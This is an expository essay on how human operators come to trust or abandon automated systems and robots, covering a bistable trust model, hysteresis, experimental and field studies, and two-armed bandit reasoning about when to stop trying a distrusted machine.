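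The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on the automation as one of several causes. It also named the cruise line's failure to train them properly, flaws in the design of the bridge system and in the procedures for using it, and the second officer's failure to act on what he was told. The GPS receiver's warning sounded for one second, in a room behind the main console, and the installer had not connected the louder external alarm that was available. If that alarm had been connected, the officers would have learned of the fault shortly after leaving Bermuda, however much they trusted the GPS.

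## When does the loop have two stable outcomes?

A system is bistable if it has two stable states under the same conditions, so the one it settles in depends on its history. In an autonomy allocation loop, this would mean that two equally skilled operators with identical controllers could end up with opposite opinions of those controllers, and that each opinion would persist after small shocks. Lock-in does not require bistability, because some good robots would end up unused whatever the operator thought of them at the start.

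### A minimal model

A single equation is enough to show what bistability depends on. It is a made-up illustration, simpler than Gao and Lee's model, and nobody has fitted it to data. The operator's trust T changes at the rate

dT/dt = u(T)(q − T) + (1 − u(T))(T₀ − T).

Here u(T) is the chance that she engages the robot on any occasion. While the robot is on, her trust moves towards q, the success rate she perceives. While it is off, her trust moves towards T₀, the belief she holds without evidence. If the robot were always on, she would close about 63 per cent of the gap between T and q in one unit of time. The chance of engaging it follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve,

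u(T) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(T − m))),

where m is her own success rate by hand, which she is assumed to know. When T equals m, she engages the robot half the time. The steepness k describes how sharply her choice responds to the difference between the two.

Take q = 0.9, T₀ = 0.3, m = 0.6 and k = 20. With trust at 0.3, she tries the robot on about one occasion in 400. With trust at 0.9, she works by hand equally rarely. Trust stops changing where

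T = T₀ + (q − T₀) × u(T),

which has solutions at about 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90. The outer two are stable. The middle one is a tipping point, where the upward and downward pulls balance exactly. At 0.65, she engages the robot 73 per cent of the time and sees enough successes for her trust to keep rising. At 0.55, she engages it only 27 per cent of the time and her trust sinks.

The tipping point exists because a small change in trust feeds back on itself. Near 0.6, a rise of 0.01 in trust makes her 5 percentage points more likely to engage the robot, and the extra evidence raises the level her trust is heading for by 0.03. That is more than the original rise, so trust goes on climbing. When m lies midway between T₀ and q, as it does here, there are two stable states only if

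k(q − T₀) / 4 > 1.

The left-hand side is 3 in this example. With k = 5 it is 0.75, and the only stable state is 0.6. She then ends up using the robot half the time from any starting point, which is too little for a robot this good. When m is not midway, the condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient.

The steepness of the curve for real people is hard to determine. Gao and Lee fitted a curve with a steepness of 5.13 to their simulated operators, which would leave only one stable state here. However, that curve pools many operators, and because of the model's switching thresholds, some happen to be in automatic while others happen to be in manual. Mixing them makes the curve look flatter than any one person's choices. The steepness probably also varies by task. Where reliance is a matter of degree, as Lee and See say it often is, a person can hand over a little more work as trust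 grows, so the curve is gentler.

### What removes the low state

The table changes one thing at a time and leaves the rest of the example as it was.

| Change | Stable states | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 and 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Less steep choice, k = 5 | 0.60 | None |
| Perfect robot, q = 1 | 0.30 and 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Weaker robot, q = 0.7 | 0.30 | None |
| Favourable prior, T₀ = 0.7 | 0.90 | None |
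| Robot's performance visible from manual mode | 0.90 | None |
| Forced use on 10 per cent of occasions | 0.36 and 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Forced use on 25 per cent of occasions | 0.90 | None |

Improving the robot hardly helps. The low state remains even with a perfect robot, because an operator who almost never switches it on almost never sees the improvement. The weaker robot produces lock-in without bistability. At 0.7 it is still better than her 0.6 by hand, but she gives it up even if she trusts it completely at first, because her trust falls toward her low prior whenever she works by hand.

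Any prior above about 0.45 removes the low state, even though 0.45 is well below her confidence in herself, so the prior does not have to be as high as 0.7. Her trust then never falls so far that she stops trying the robot, and her occasional trials raise it to the high state.

Visible evidence and forced use work in the same way. If she can see the robot's performance from manual mode, her trust moves towards 0.9 whichever mode she is in. If a supervisor makes her use the robot on a fixed share f of occasions, she gets part of that evidence. In the equation, this has the same effect as raising T₀ to T₀ + f(q − T₀). The low state disappears when f exceeds about 24 per cent.

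Below that level, forced use raises her trust only a little. At 10 per cent, her trust settles at 0.36, then falls back to 0.30 when the supervisor stops forcing use. Above that level, the supervisor can stop once her trust has passed 0.6, because she then keeps the robot running by choice. But her trust rises slowly when forced use is only just above the level. Starting from 0.3, it takes about 18 units of time to reach 0.6 with forced use at 25 per cent, but less than 2 at 50 per cent.

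### If trust stays put without evidence

These results depend on the assumption that her trust drifts back towards T₀ while the robot is off, which Gao and Lee's data could not test. If her trust stays put instead, the equation becomes

dT/dt = u(T)(q − T),

and the only stable state is 0.9. Strictly speaking, the low state has gone. But an operator who starts at 0.3 still takes about 38 units of time to reach 0.6, compared with 0.7 if the robot were always on. At k = 40 she takes about 7,000. If she never touches a robot that she rates below herself, her trust is frozen at whatever value it had when she stopped.

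Between these cases, whether the low state lasts depends on how fast she forgets compared with how fast she learns. In the main example, it lasts only if her trust drifts back at more than about one-fourteenth of the speed at which it responds to evidence. If the drift is slower, her rare trials of the robot eventually move her out of the low state.

Frozen trust and a stable low state are easy to confuse from outside, but a small gain in trust lasts only when trust is frozen. Suppose a colleague's demonstration raises the operator's trust from 0.3 to 0.4. If her trust is frozen, it stays at 0.4, and a few more demonstrations can carry it past 0.6 even if they are months apart. In the bistable case it sinks back to 0.3 between demonstrations, so they have to come close together, or a single one has to be convincing enough to take her past the tipping point.

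### The same equation with a bad robot

Suppose the robot succeeds half the time and the operator notices one failure in five. Its perceived success rate q is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, the same as for the good robot, so the stable states are again 0.30 and 0.90, with the tipping point at 0.60. But the operator would do better by hand this time, so the low state leads her to the right choice and the high state to the wrong one.

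Her trust and behaviour don't show which of the two robots she has, so measures that cure disuse can do harm. With a prior of 0.7, or with forced use on 25 per cent of occasions, she would end up trusting the bad robot from any starting point. Better detection does separate the two robots, because the high state disappears if she notices more than about 49 per cent of the bad robot's failures. This threshold is below the break-even rate of 80 per cent for the same success rates because here her low prior also pulls her trust down. The calculation assumes that her detection rate is fixed. If she watches less as her trust grows, the high state is harder to remove.

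### Hysteresis

Bistable systems show hysteresis, which means that undoing a change does not undo its effect. Suppose the operator trusts the good robot and its perceived success rate slowly falls. Her trust declines gradually until the rate reaches about 0.75, where the high state disappears and her trust drops to about 0.30. Restoring the rate to 0.9 does not bring her trust back, and neither would raising it to 1.

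Changes in her own performance can have the same effect. With the robot at 0.9, both states exist while her manual success rate is between about 0.47 and 0.73. If the manual task gets hard enough that her rate falls below 0.47, she switches to the robot and keeps using it after the task gets easier again. If her rate rises above 0.73 for a while, she stops using the robot and does not return to it when her rate falls back to 0.6.

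Writers on trust also use "hysteresis" for a weaker effect. Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues, in *Human Autonomy Teaming*, propose a model of trust in autonomous systems inspired by the hysteresis cycle of materials, and describe it as a delayed effect, or inertia. With inertia, trust also falls along one path and recovers along another, but the gap between the paths closes if conditions change slowly enough, whereas in a bistable loop it remains however slowly they change. Researchers who introduce a fault and repair it within an hour could easily mistake inertia for bistability.

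### Overreliance that spreads between people

The published model mathematically closest to this one, from Biswas (2026), *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulates a group of 400 people who repeatedly face a task and can solve it alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or check the answer first. Each person has a belief about how often the AI is correct, partly correct or wrong. Checking an answer reveals which it is. Accepting it unchecked gives a weaker signal that is biased toward optimism, so a failure can look like a better result, much as unnoticed failures do for the dairy operator.

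The people also see one another, and Biswas compared two ways this could matter. When people learned from their neighbours' experiences with the AI, their trust became more alike, but overreliance, which counts unchecked answers weighted by how wrong they were, stayed at 0.30 to 0.31. When unchecked use by neighbours also made unchecked use more attractive, overreliance rose to about 0.51. As Biswas increased the strength of this social proof from 0 to 0.6, people went from checking 29% of the time to 0.2%, even though the AI had not become worse. People stopped checking because they saw others not checking, and this gave others still less reason to check.

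In a simplified version where everyone is alike, the share u of people who use the AI unchecked settles where

u = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(su − c))).

Here k is again the steepness of choice, s is the strength of social proof, and c is the advantage of being careful. The resting points of the single-operator model obey the same equation, with q − T₀ in place of s and m − T₀ in place of c. People in the social-proof model respond to what their neighbours do, whereas the single operator responds to the evidence her own behaviour produces. Two stable states require c to lie within a limited range and ks > 4, which is the earlier condition with s in place of q − T₀.

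The full simulation satisfies the first requirement, since k is 10 and s goes up to 0.6, but it shows no hysteresis. Populations that began with high trust and populations that began with low trust ended up in the same place at every strength of social proof, even when Biswas raised k to 30. One reason is that the range for c is narrow, running only from about 0.26 to 0.34 when k = 10 and s = 0.6. Biswas also points to chance, differences between people, and the way the advantage of care keeps changing as people learn. The result is a smooth slide into overreliance, which Biswas expects to be harder to notice in real workplaces than a sudden switch.

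Biswas then tried to reverse the decline in checking for hard tasks with a poor AI, where people checked only 4 per cent of the time. Making checking strongly visible to neighbours raised it to 100 per cent, though a weaker version of this measure restored it only partly. Weakening the influence of unchecked use raised checking to 17 per cent. Making checks easier raised it to 12 per cent but did not reduce the harm from people's mistaken choices, because neighbours still made unchecked use look normal. These figures come from simulated people, and Biswas presents them as hypotheses to test. For some known patterns, the model reproduces only the direction, not the size.

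### Two stable states without mistaken trust

Several other models from 2026 have two stable states for a different reason: people lose skills they do not use. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models one learner's skill and the share of tasks she delegates to an AI. Her skill grows with practice and decays with delegation, and she delegates more whenever the AI does better than she would alone. Her skill has one stable level if she delegates a fixed share of tasks, but if the share responds to performance, she ends up either highly skilled and working alone or unskilled and delegating everything. With a better AI, more starting points lead to the unskilled state.

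Huang and Vishnoi's learner can compare the AI's performance with her own however much of the task she delegates, so missing evidence does not cause the two stable outcomes. In the unskilled state, she is right that the AI does the task better than she now can. Telling her both true success rates would not change her choice, so by that test her trust is not locked in. Her own ability, m, has changed, whereas the single-operator model holds it fixed. Trust can still make matters worse, because more starting points lead to the unskilled state in a variant where the learner overestimates the AI.

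*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a population whose members copy whoever is doing better. In the simplest version, where fully skilled work by hand is worth 1, most people adopt AI when its benefit rises to about 0.93 and abandon it only when the benefit falls to about 0.33. When each person has an individual skill level, these turning points move to about 0.96 and 0.79. The gap narrows because people who work by hand stay in practice, so their work holds its value even as average skill declines. Enough random switching between the two ways of working leaves only one stable outcome, much as forced use does for the single operator.

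A related analysis, *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026), removes that random experimentation and finds that skill loss alone is enough to produce two stable states and hysteresis. Once everyone makes the same choice, nobody has an example of the alternative to copy, so nobody switches.

Having only one stable state is not always better. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) models one user's competence and reliance on a tool. When competence is hard enough to acquire in this model, the hysteresis disappears, and the single remaining state has lower competence than the good state it replaces. Similarly, removing the tipping point for the weaker robot in the table leaves only disuse.

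### What has been fitted to people

Researchers have fitted parts of the loop to people's behaviour more often than the whole loop. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) reports a study of how trust responds to performance, in which 51 people supervised an autonomous robotic system. Trust was best described as ambivalent for 59.2 per cent of them, pessimistic for 32.6 per cent and optimistic for 8.2 per cent. The paper takes this as evidence that only some people respond symmetrically to good and bad performance. The equation above treats every operator as symmetric, so it would misdescribe a sizeable minority.

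*A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023) links trust to choice with a model trained and validated on data from 340 people. The model captures how likely they were to rely on automation for each combination of high or low trust and high or low self-confidence. Together with Gao and Lee's fit to 24 people, this is reasonable support for the separate steps of the loop. But whether the loop has two stable states depends on the combined strength of the steps and on what happens to trust while the robot is off.

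The models that do predict several outcomes have much less data behind them. Huang and Vishnoi describe their model as qualitative, not as a calibrated account of human behaviour. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses variables close to those of the autonomy loop (trust, detected error and the burden of checking), but its claim that users move towards stable patterns is theoretical. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models capability and delegation, and takes one of its rates from observed losses of capability, not from measurements of trust.

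A direct test would give two groups of people the same robot but different first impressions of it, let them choose freely when to use it, and run long enough to rule out slow recovery. If the loop is bistable, the groups should continue to differ even after a small nudge to either, whereas they should converge if it has one stable state.

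## Do people get stuck in practice?

The evidence from real people is mixed. Operators tend to leave a machine in the mode they first chose, and people who get feedback only when they trust someone stay more suspicious than people who always get it. But some people refuse to use a machine even after seeing clear evidence that it does better than they do, which a lack of evidence cannot explain.

### Operators who kept to one mode

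In experiments that Lee and Moray published in 1992 and 1994, people ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days. The plant had three subsystems, and participants could easily switch each one between manual and automatic control. One subsystem failed from time to time. After each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control.

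According to *A Framework of Automation Use*, a United States Army report by Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), participants who had set a subsystem to manual or automatic were unlikely to change it again in that session, even after a failure. Some people favoured manual control and others automatic. Trust also failed to recover fully in the 1992 experiment, the result that Gao and Lee tried to explain.

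The disuse trap is only one possible explanation for this pattern. The faulty subsystem failed in both modes, so participants could not escape the fault by switching. People who had chosen automatic control also kept it after failures, which is the opposite of disuse. Some participants may simply have preferred one mode. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992) predicted people's use of automatic controllers from their trust, their self-confidence and a fixed bias for each person, which corresponded to their general attitude towards automation. An operator with a strong bias towards manual control might stay in manual no matter how much of the controller's behaviour she could see.

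Muir and Moray, who used the milk plant on which the dairy example is based, found in 1996 that, with a few exceptions, trust changed very little as operators gained experience. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and worked by hand when they distrusted it.

Any sign of incompetence significantly reduced operators' trust, even an error that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component also spread to another function of the same component, but not to separate components. An operator could therefore stop using a pump controller entirely because of a harmless error in one function, and would then no longer see what it does well.

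However, Muir and Moray also found that people monitored automation more when they trusted it less, and John Lee found the same in the last of his four experiments. This works against the trap, because a sceptical operator gets better evidence about the controller than a trusting one does, as long as she leaves it running.

Steady trust is also hard to interpret, because operators may be getting no new evidence, or new evidence that agrees with what they already thought. Jieun Lee repeated the milk plant experiment with 12 male students, and later with engineering students, and found instead that trust grew as people used the plant and that faults had a fairly small effect on it. Her participants were students using an unfamiliar simulation, but the two sets of experiments were so similar that the stability Muir and Moray found cannot be a general rule.

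### Feedback only from the people you trust

None of these experiments varied whether people could see the machine's performance while they were not using it. The most direct test of whether this matters concerns trust between strangers. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, showed participants short videos of other people and had them decide whether to trust each one in a game for money. Some participants found out after every decision whether the other person was trustworthy. Others found out only about the people they had decided to trust, and a third group never found out.

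In *The Trust Gap*, the psychologist Jeremy Dean describes a study in which 120 participants watched 56 videos. Each participant could keep €7.50 or hand it over to another person. If they handed it over, the pot could grow to €30, and the other person could then give them half. Trusting was the better bet if the chance of getting €15 back was above 50 per cent. On average, participants put that chance at 52 per cent, which would make trusting barely worthwhile, but it was actually 80 per cent.

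Those who got feedback after every decision raised their estimate to 71 per cent and handed over the money 70.1 per cent of the time. On these figures, full feedback closed about two-thirds of the gap. In *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* (Psychologie Aktuell), Fetchenhauer and colleagues say the underestimation "vanishes" with full feedback, but nine percentage points remained. People who got feedback only after trusting remained more cynical than those who always got it.

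It is not obvious why they should have. Someone who trusts 50 strangers out of 100 and sees 40 of them share the money has good evidence that most people share. One possible explanation is that she assumes the other 50 would have cheated her, and so counts only 40 trustworthy people in 100. The over-trusting operator who counts every unchecked batch as good makes the same kind of mistake, treating an outcome she never saw as proof that she chose correctly.

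This is good evidence that one-sided feedback helps to preserve distrust, but weaker evidence that it creates distrust, because participants already had a low opinion of strangers. The comparison with robots is also inexact. Each video showed a new person, so a participant who turned one down could still learn from the next. An operator who switches off her only controller has no other to learn from, which could make her more stuck than the people in the game. But she may hold her opinion of a new machine less firmly than an opinion about human nature.

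### Robots that failed early

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) made a robot's autonomous mode unreliable at different points in a run. The drops in reliability affected participants' trust, as well as how often and when they switched modes. Participants tied their trust more closely to their own actions than to the robot's performance. If operators generally do this, then when a robot becomes reliable again, their trust may recover less than its success rate would suggest.

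A later experiment by Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), reported in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, measured trust during the run as well as afterwards. Early failures reduced trust, but the loss did not show in ratings at the end of the run. Trust also showed inertia. Lee and Moray collected their ratings at the end of each session, so they could also have missed early losses. This matters for the disuse trap because an operator who loses confidence early may change mode then, and the reason would not show in a questionnaire an hour later.

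The 2013 experiment also tested a display of the robot's confidence in itself, which changed how people divided control with the robot, independently of trust. Yanco, who worked on the experiment, reports in *Designing Robots for Humans* that the display made no difference to trust, improved choices about who should be in control, and increased workload and mode switching. A project report on the grants database Grantome agrees about the workload but states that status feedback can improve trust. If Yanco's summary is right, an operator can start using a robot more sensibly without trusting it more, so ending disuse does not always depend on repairing trust.

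These experiments could not show whether operators get stuck for long. In at least the 2012 study, Desai and colleagues chose scenarios that forced people to use the autonomous mode and kept their attention on how it performed. That is a sensible way to study reactions to failure, but it gives participants evidence that a person in the disuse trap lacks.

### Signallers who step in

Real jobs last long enough for a trap to form. *Understanding Is Key*, by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, reports a field study of British railway signallers using Automated Route Setting (ARS), which sets train routes from the timetable and decides which trains go first when some are late. The researchers watched 21 signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres, in 90-minute sessions, and noted what the signaller was doing every five seconds. All the signallers had used ARS for at least five years.

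Only one of these signallers chose not to use ARS during the observation. Earlier research had found that signallers seldom switch it off completely, and mainly during extreme disruption. They usually leave it running and step in when needed, either by disabling it on one section of track or by setting a route before ARS does. Signallers spent an average of 9 per cent of their time on these interventions, ranging from 1 to 19 per cent. Laboratory studies usually let people only switch a machine on or off, so they may exaggerate how often distrust leads people to abandon it altogether.

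The signallers who intervened least were more likely to agree that they trusted ARS and understood how it worked. The researchers grouped 19 signallers by how much they monitored, how much they intervened and how much time they spent on things other than signalling. Testing 19 questionnaire statements against each of these three groupings gives 57 comparisons, of which about three would reach the usual level of significance by chance. Nine reached it, including seven on intervention, so the link between intervention and trust is probably real. But unlike in the pasteurisation experiments, trust did not differ between signallers who monitored a lot and those who monitored little.

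A single observation cannot show whether signallers intervene because they distrust ARS or distrust it because they intervene before they can see what it would do. ARS does not indicate which route it is about to set, so a signaller who always steps in at one junction when a train is late will never find out how ARS would have handled it. Seeing ARS deal with most of the traffic gives the signaller plenty of evidence about the system in general, but none about late trains at that junction, so a wrong opinion about that junction could last for years. The study did not test for such small traps, which would be easy to miss in a questionnaire about ARS as a whole.

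The signalling centres also had different reputations, with staff at one reportedly using ARS little and staff at another using it a great deal. The observations do not show the clean split that two stable states could produce if new signallers picked up the habits of the people around them. Signallers spent 9 and 12 per cent of their time intervening at the two workstations in the low-use centre, and 4 and 13 per cent at those in the high-use centre. The researchers happened to observe one signaller twice at the same workstation on trouble-free days. He intervened far more on one day than on the other, for reasons they could not explain, so his behaviour, at least, was not stuck.

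### Refusing a better machine

In a 1999 experiment by Moes, Knox, Pierce and Beck, students completed 200 trials, making their own decision in each before seeing an automated aid's. The researchers then told them that the aid had made half as many errors as they had. Dzindolet and colleagues report that 67 per cent still chose to ignore the aid. Hidden evidence cannot explain this result, because the students had seen the aid's decisions and been told how its errors compared with their own.

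Dzindolet and others used a similar procedure in experiments published the same year. Students looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They saw the aid's answer only after they had given their own and rated their confidence in it. At the end, some students learned how many errors they and the aid had made. Each student then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's on ten randomly chosen slides, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer. Of those who knew the aid had done far better, 81 per cent chose their own answers.

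When the researchers asked for reasons in one of these experiments, 23 per cent of participants wrote that they did not trust the aid as much as themselves. Others may have had reasons unconnected with trust. The stakes were low, since a student who was right on 80 per cent of slides, with an aid that was right on 90 per cent, would give up only 50 cents on average by refusing the aid. Some students may have been willing to give up that much to rely on their own judgement. In Beck and colleagues' terms, a student who believed the figures and still refused the aid made an action error, while one who did not believe them made an appraisal error. The percentages do not distinguish between these two errors.

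People can disuse or misuse the same sort of aid, perhaps depending on whether they have already committed to an answer when they see the aid's. In a separate study with similar slides, students saw the aid's answer before giving their own and usually erred by relying on it too much. They were wrong on 27 per cent of the slides where the aid was wrong, compared with 13 per cent of those where it was right.

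Seeing a machine perform can even make people less willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose whether to tie their incentives to an algorithm's forecasts or to a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it over a worse human forecaster, even if they had seen it beat the human, so more evidence of such an algorithm's performance would have increased disuse.

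But people sometimes respond better to a fair comparison. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) told people how accurate an algorithm was and gave them training and summary feedback so they could also judge their own skill. In three experiments, this encouraged people to rely on the algorithm selectively. One reason may be that they could keep the decisions they felt sure about, whereas the students choosing coupons had to hand over all ten slides or none. The drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' experiment also regained their trust quickly.

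### Failing to learn and failing to act

A person who still does not use a machine after seeing good evidence about it may have failed to learn from the evidence, or may have learned from it but not acted on what she learned. Experiments that record only her final choice cannot distinguish the two. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed data from 240 people to examine beliefs and choices separately. Each person worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. On every trial they saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was correct, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be correct in future.

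Participants always got the feedback, whether or not they had used the AI, yet their reported belief did not change on 67.3 per cent of trials. It changed on 33 per cent of the trials where they had not used the AI and on 30 per cent of those where they had.

When opinions did change, they changed by much more than the average suggests. Biswas and colleagues compared people's changes in belief with those of an ideal statistical learner, where a slope of 1 would be a full match. The slope was 0.494 over all the trials they could classify, which looks like a general reluctance to learn, but 0.949 over only the trials where the belief moved. The second figure leaves out every trial on which people failed to revise their beliefs, so it does not show that they learned almost perfectly on the trials it covers. A low average can come from frequent small revisions or from occasional large ones.

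Some participants never moved the scale in 30 trials, and they began and finished about 30 percentage points away from the AI's real accuracy. The rest began about as far away but finished 21 points away. The feedback was equally surprising to both groups, so those who never moved the scale had as much reason to change their minds as the rest.

Even so, a participant's belief may change when their reported rating does not. Someone whose belief rises from 60 to 62 may not bother to report it, and someone else may round every answer to the nearest ten. Biswas and colleagues say their data cannot separate such habits from a real failure to learn. Each task also had only ten trials. They did not model beliefs and the decision to use the AI together, so they cannot say how often people changed their beliefs but kept making the same choice about using the AI.

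Making a robot's performance visible is therefore necessary to get some people out of the disuse trap, but not enough for others. If the dairy operator glanced at a display of the repaired controller's performance and kept her estimate at 60, she would stay in manual despite the evidence. If she raised her estimate to 85 and still worked by hand, she would be doing so for some reason other than distrust.

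### What would prove two stable states

If a survey of one workforce found that half the operators trusted and used a robot while the other half did neither, that would not show that the loop is bistable. Each person might have only one stable state, set by the kind of personal bias that John Lee measured or by how well they do the job by hand. To test for bistability, researchers would have to move people from one state towards the other and see whether they stay there or return.

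The minimal model gives different predictions for different explanations. Suppose operators have a trust of 0.3 and a success rate by hand of 0.6. A demonstration raises some operators' trust to 0.55, and a longer one raises others' to 0.65. The researchers then wait, with no further intervention by anyone.

| Explanation | Trust raised to 0.55 | Trust raised to 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Two stable states | Falls to 0.30 | Rises to 0.90 |
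| One stable state, at low trust | Falls to 0.30 | Falls to 0.30 |
| One stable state, at high trust | Rises to 0.90 | Rises to 0.90 |
| Trust does not change while the robot is off | Stays at 0.55 | Rises to 0.90 |

The last row assumes that an operator never uses a robot she rates below herself. Researchers would need both the shorter and the longer demonstration. With only the shorter one, they could not distinguish two stable states from a single low one, and with only the longer one, they could not distinguish two stable states from trust that does not change without evidence. Real people would also have different tipping points, so researchers would need several sizes of demonstration and a measure of each person's manual skill.

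None of the studies above does this. Fetchenhauer and Dunning varied the feedback but did not raise or lower people's opinions to see whether they returned. Desai and colleagues varied when the robot failed, which could give people different first impressions, but their scenarios kept people using it. Lee and Moray let people choose freely for three days, but the fault occurred in whichever mode they chose. The railway would be a good place to try this, since signallers use the same system for years. A researcher could ask a signaller who has turned ARS off to run it for a few shifts, then let him choose and check some months later whether he still uses it.

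## When is it reasonable to stop using a distrusted robot?

An operator in the disuse trap is using the wrong mode, but she may have chosen it by sound reasoning. Trying the robot has a downside, and she may have too few tasks left for the benefits of a trial to outweigh it. The standard model of this trade-off is the two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A person chooses repeatedly between two options and learns how good an option is only by choosing it. The biostatistician Thompson posed the problem in 1933 (Jacko, *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, 2019), and its uses now range from clinical trials to online advertising.

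### What a trial is worth

Suppose an operator knows that she succeeds on 60 per cent of tasks by hand. She knows nothing about the robot, so she starts with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Her estimate of its success rate is therefore 50 per cent. If she thinks only about the next task, she works by hand because her own success rate is higher. Working by hand tells her nothing about the robot, so her estimate doesn't change and she never tries it, however many tasks she has.

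An operator who looks ahead also considers what a trial could teach her. After s successes and f failures, her estimate of the robot is

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2),

so one success raises it to 2/3 and one failure lowers it to 1/3. With three tasks left, she expects 1.8 successes by hand. If she tries the robot first, she expects 0.5 successes from that task. After a failure, she does the other two by hand and expects 1.2. After a success, she uses the robot again. A second success raises her estimate to 3/4, so she keeps the robot for the last task, while a failure lowers it to 1/2, so she does the last task by hand. Those two tasks together give her

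2/3 + (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 0.6) = 1.367.

The whole plan is therefore worth 0.5 + (0.5 × 1.367) + (0.5 × 1.2) = 1.783 successes, slightly less than working by hand. With four tasks left, the three tasks after a first success are worth 2.067, so the plan is worth 0.5 + (0.5 × 2.067) + (0.5 × 1.8) = 2.433, slightly more than the 2.4 she expects by hand.

| Tasks left | Expected successes by hand | Expected successes if she tries the robot first |
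|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.200 | 1.133 |
| 3 | 1.800 | 1.783 |
| 4 | 2.400 | 2.433 |
| 5 | 3.000 | 3.087 |

The first trial always lowers her expected successes on that task by 0.1, from 0.6 to 0.5. It benefits her only if the robot succeeds, because after a failure she goes back to what she would have done anyway. With three tasks left, a success is worth an extra 0.167 on the remaining two. She expects the robot to succeed half the time, so the information is worth 0.083, less than the 0.1 she gives up. With four tasks left, a success is worth an extra 0.267, so the information is worth 0.133, more than she gives up. In general, the value of information is the expected gain from choosing better later, and it is zero if no result would change her choice.

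The value of trying the robot also has an upper limit. If a single trial revealed the robot's exact success rate, there would be a 0.4 probability that it exceeded her own rate of 0.6, and in that case it would be 0.2 higher on average. Perfect information is therefore worth an average of 0.08 successes for each task she has left.

Whether to try the robot also depends on how the remaining tasks are divided. One operator with four tasks should try it, but four operators with one task each would all work by hand if each cared only about her own result. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) analyses a similar situation, in which short-sighted people choose in turn after seeing all earlier choices and results. If the better option happens to fail the first time and the worse one succeeds, everyone afterwards can stay with the worse one. According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*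 (2026), such failures remain substantially likely even when people begin with many observations of both options. A shared logbook would therefore not be enough to get a crew out of the disuse trap, because someone still has to use the robot to produce new results.

### Good decisions that end badly

An operator who looks ahead is less likely to miss out on a good robot, but she still might. Suppose the robot's true success rate is 90 per cent and she has four tasks. It fails on the first task with probability 0.1, and it succeeds on the first but fails on the second with probability 0.09. In both cases her best plan is to do the remaining tasks by hand, so 19 per cent of the time she gives up a robot that is much better than she is.

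More tasks would make her more patient, but even with an endless supply she may give up on a good robot if she values early successes more than late ones. Suppose each success is worth 0.9 times as much as one on the task before. All her future tasks together then count for as much as nine tasks now. Trying the robot once is clearly worthwhile. If it fails, though, her estimate drops to 1/3, and she would expect to lose 0.267 of a success by trying it again. Even if that second trial revealed the robot's exact rate, she would expect to gain only about 0.021 of a success per future task, or 0.19 in total. She should therefore stop, and because working by hand gives her no new evidence, she should never start again. This means she has at least a 10 per cent chance of permanently abandoning a robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

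If each success is instead worth 0.99 times the one before, she will tolerate more failures. But three failures at the start are still enough to make her stop using the robot for good, which happens with the same robot in at least 1 in 1,000 cases.

Economists call this incomplete learning. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. According to Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, he found that a seller who chooses optimally among a finite set of prices may never learn the truth about demand. McLennan showed in 1984 that the same can happen when the seller can choose any price in a range. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, generalised Rothschild's result.

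The result depends on discounting, or valuing later successes less. Someone with unlimited tasks and no discounting can reasonably keep testing both options forever, at longer and longer intervals. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) gives conditions under which a person eventually learns the truth about a risky option only if she spends unlimited time on it.

An operator can therefore be in the disuse trap without having made a mistake. She meets the test for lock-in because she would choose differently if she knew the robot's true success rate. But finding out was not worth what she would have lost by testing the robot. Reducing that loss would help her, but training her to reason better about evidence would not.

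### The hot stove effect

Operators are more likely to go on underrating a robot than overrating it. An operator who underrates the robot stops using it and so gets no new evidence to correct her opinion, while one who overrates it keeps using it and can discover the mistake. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one. They showed that people who repeat whatever has worked become biased against options that look worse at first than they are. The bias is strongest against risky or new options, and a newly installed robot can be both.

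Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the bias arises even if the operator only uses the robot less after bad results, without giving up on it completely. In his example, a learner tries an option twice. Its payoffs have a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the average of the two payoffs is positive, she tries the option ten more times, and if it is negative, only once more. She then takes the plain average of all the payoffs. Across many such learners, the mean of these final averages is −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of learners end with a negative average.

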